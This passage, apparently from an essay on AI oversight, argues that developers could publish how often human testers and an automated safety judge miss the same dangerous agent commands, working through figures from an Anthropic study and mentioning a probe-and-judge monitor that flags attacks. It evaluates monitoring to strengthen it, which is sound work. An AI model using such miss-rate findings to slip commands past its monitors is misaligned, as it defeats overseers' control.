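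Developers could publish such measurements without much extra work. Anthropic's study with paid testers has enough data to calculate how often people and auto mode missed the same dangerous commands, though Anthropic doesn't do so. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, but they refused only 6. Requiring both to approve each command would have reduced auto mode's miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Some commands were probably harder to recognize as dangerous, so the overlap doesn't show that people and the judge share a flaw. The same calculation for Anthropic's probe and judge would require only a record of which attacks each one flagged.
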